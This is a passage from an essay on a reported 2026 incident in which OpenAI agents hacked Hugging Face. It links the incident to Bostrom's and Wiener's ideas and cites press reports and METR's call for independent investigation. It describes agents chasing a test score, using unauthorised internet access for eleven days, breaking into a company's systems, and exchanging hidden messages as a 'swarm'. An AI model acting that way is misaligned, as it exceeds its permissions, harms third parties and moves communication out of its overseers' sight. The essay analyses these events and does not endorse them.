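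The agents also behaved differently from the ones Bostrom described. He expected a capable agent to protect its final goal, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) observes that he answers some objections by supposing such goals could be stable and overwhelming. OpenAI's agents picked up goals from one another. They were more like Hayles's navy crew, who found their solution together, than a single-minded chess robot, although nobody in charge had directed the agents. An agent without a fixed final goal can evidently still do things its makers didn't intend.

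These agents used considerable skill to chase a test score, which illustrates Bostrom's thesis about capability and goals without proving it in general. Whether AI systems will become capable enough to defeat humanity is still an open question. Breaking into a company's computers takes far less capability than that, the agents interfered with each other, and OpenAI began stopping the tests after a security alert on 19 July. But by then the agents had had unauthorised internet access for eleven days. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorised messages in May, but the leaders who responded to a related problem in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. In 1960 Wiener had described operators in this position, who could turn a machine off but had no way of knowing when they should.

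Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, though agents had first left messages for each other in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to find out whether particular training runs taught agents to misbehave and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause.

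One possible cause is cultural. The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", words that language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that join forces. This choice of words doesn't show that the stories affected what the agents did, and OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages began because it had trained agents to work together on other tasks. Researchers could test whether such stories affect behaviour by training two otherwise identical models, one without the stories, and comparing what they do. If they behaved differently, engineers would have a practical reason to study how people have imagined machines.
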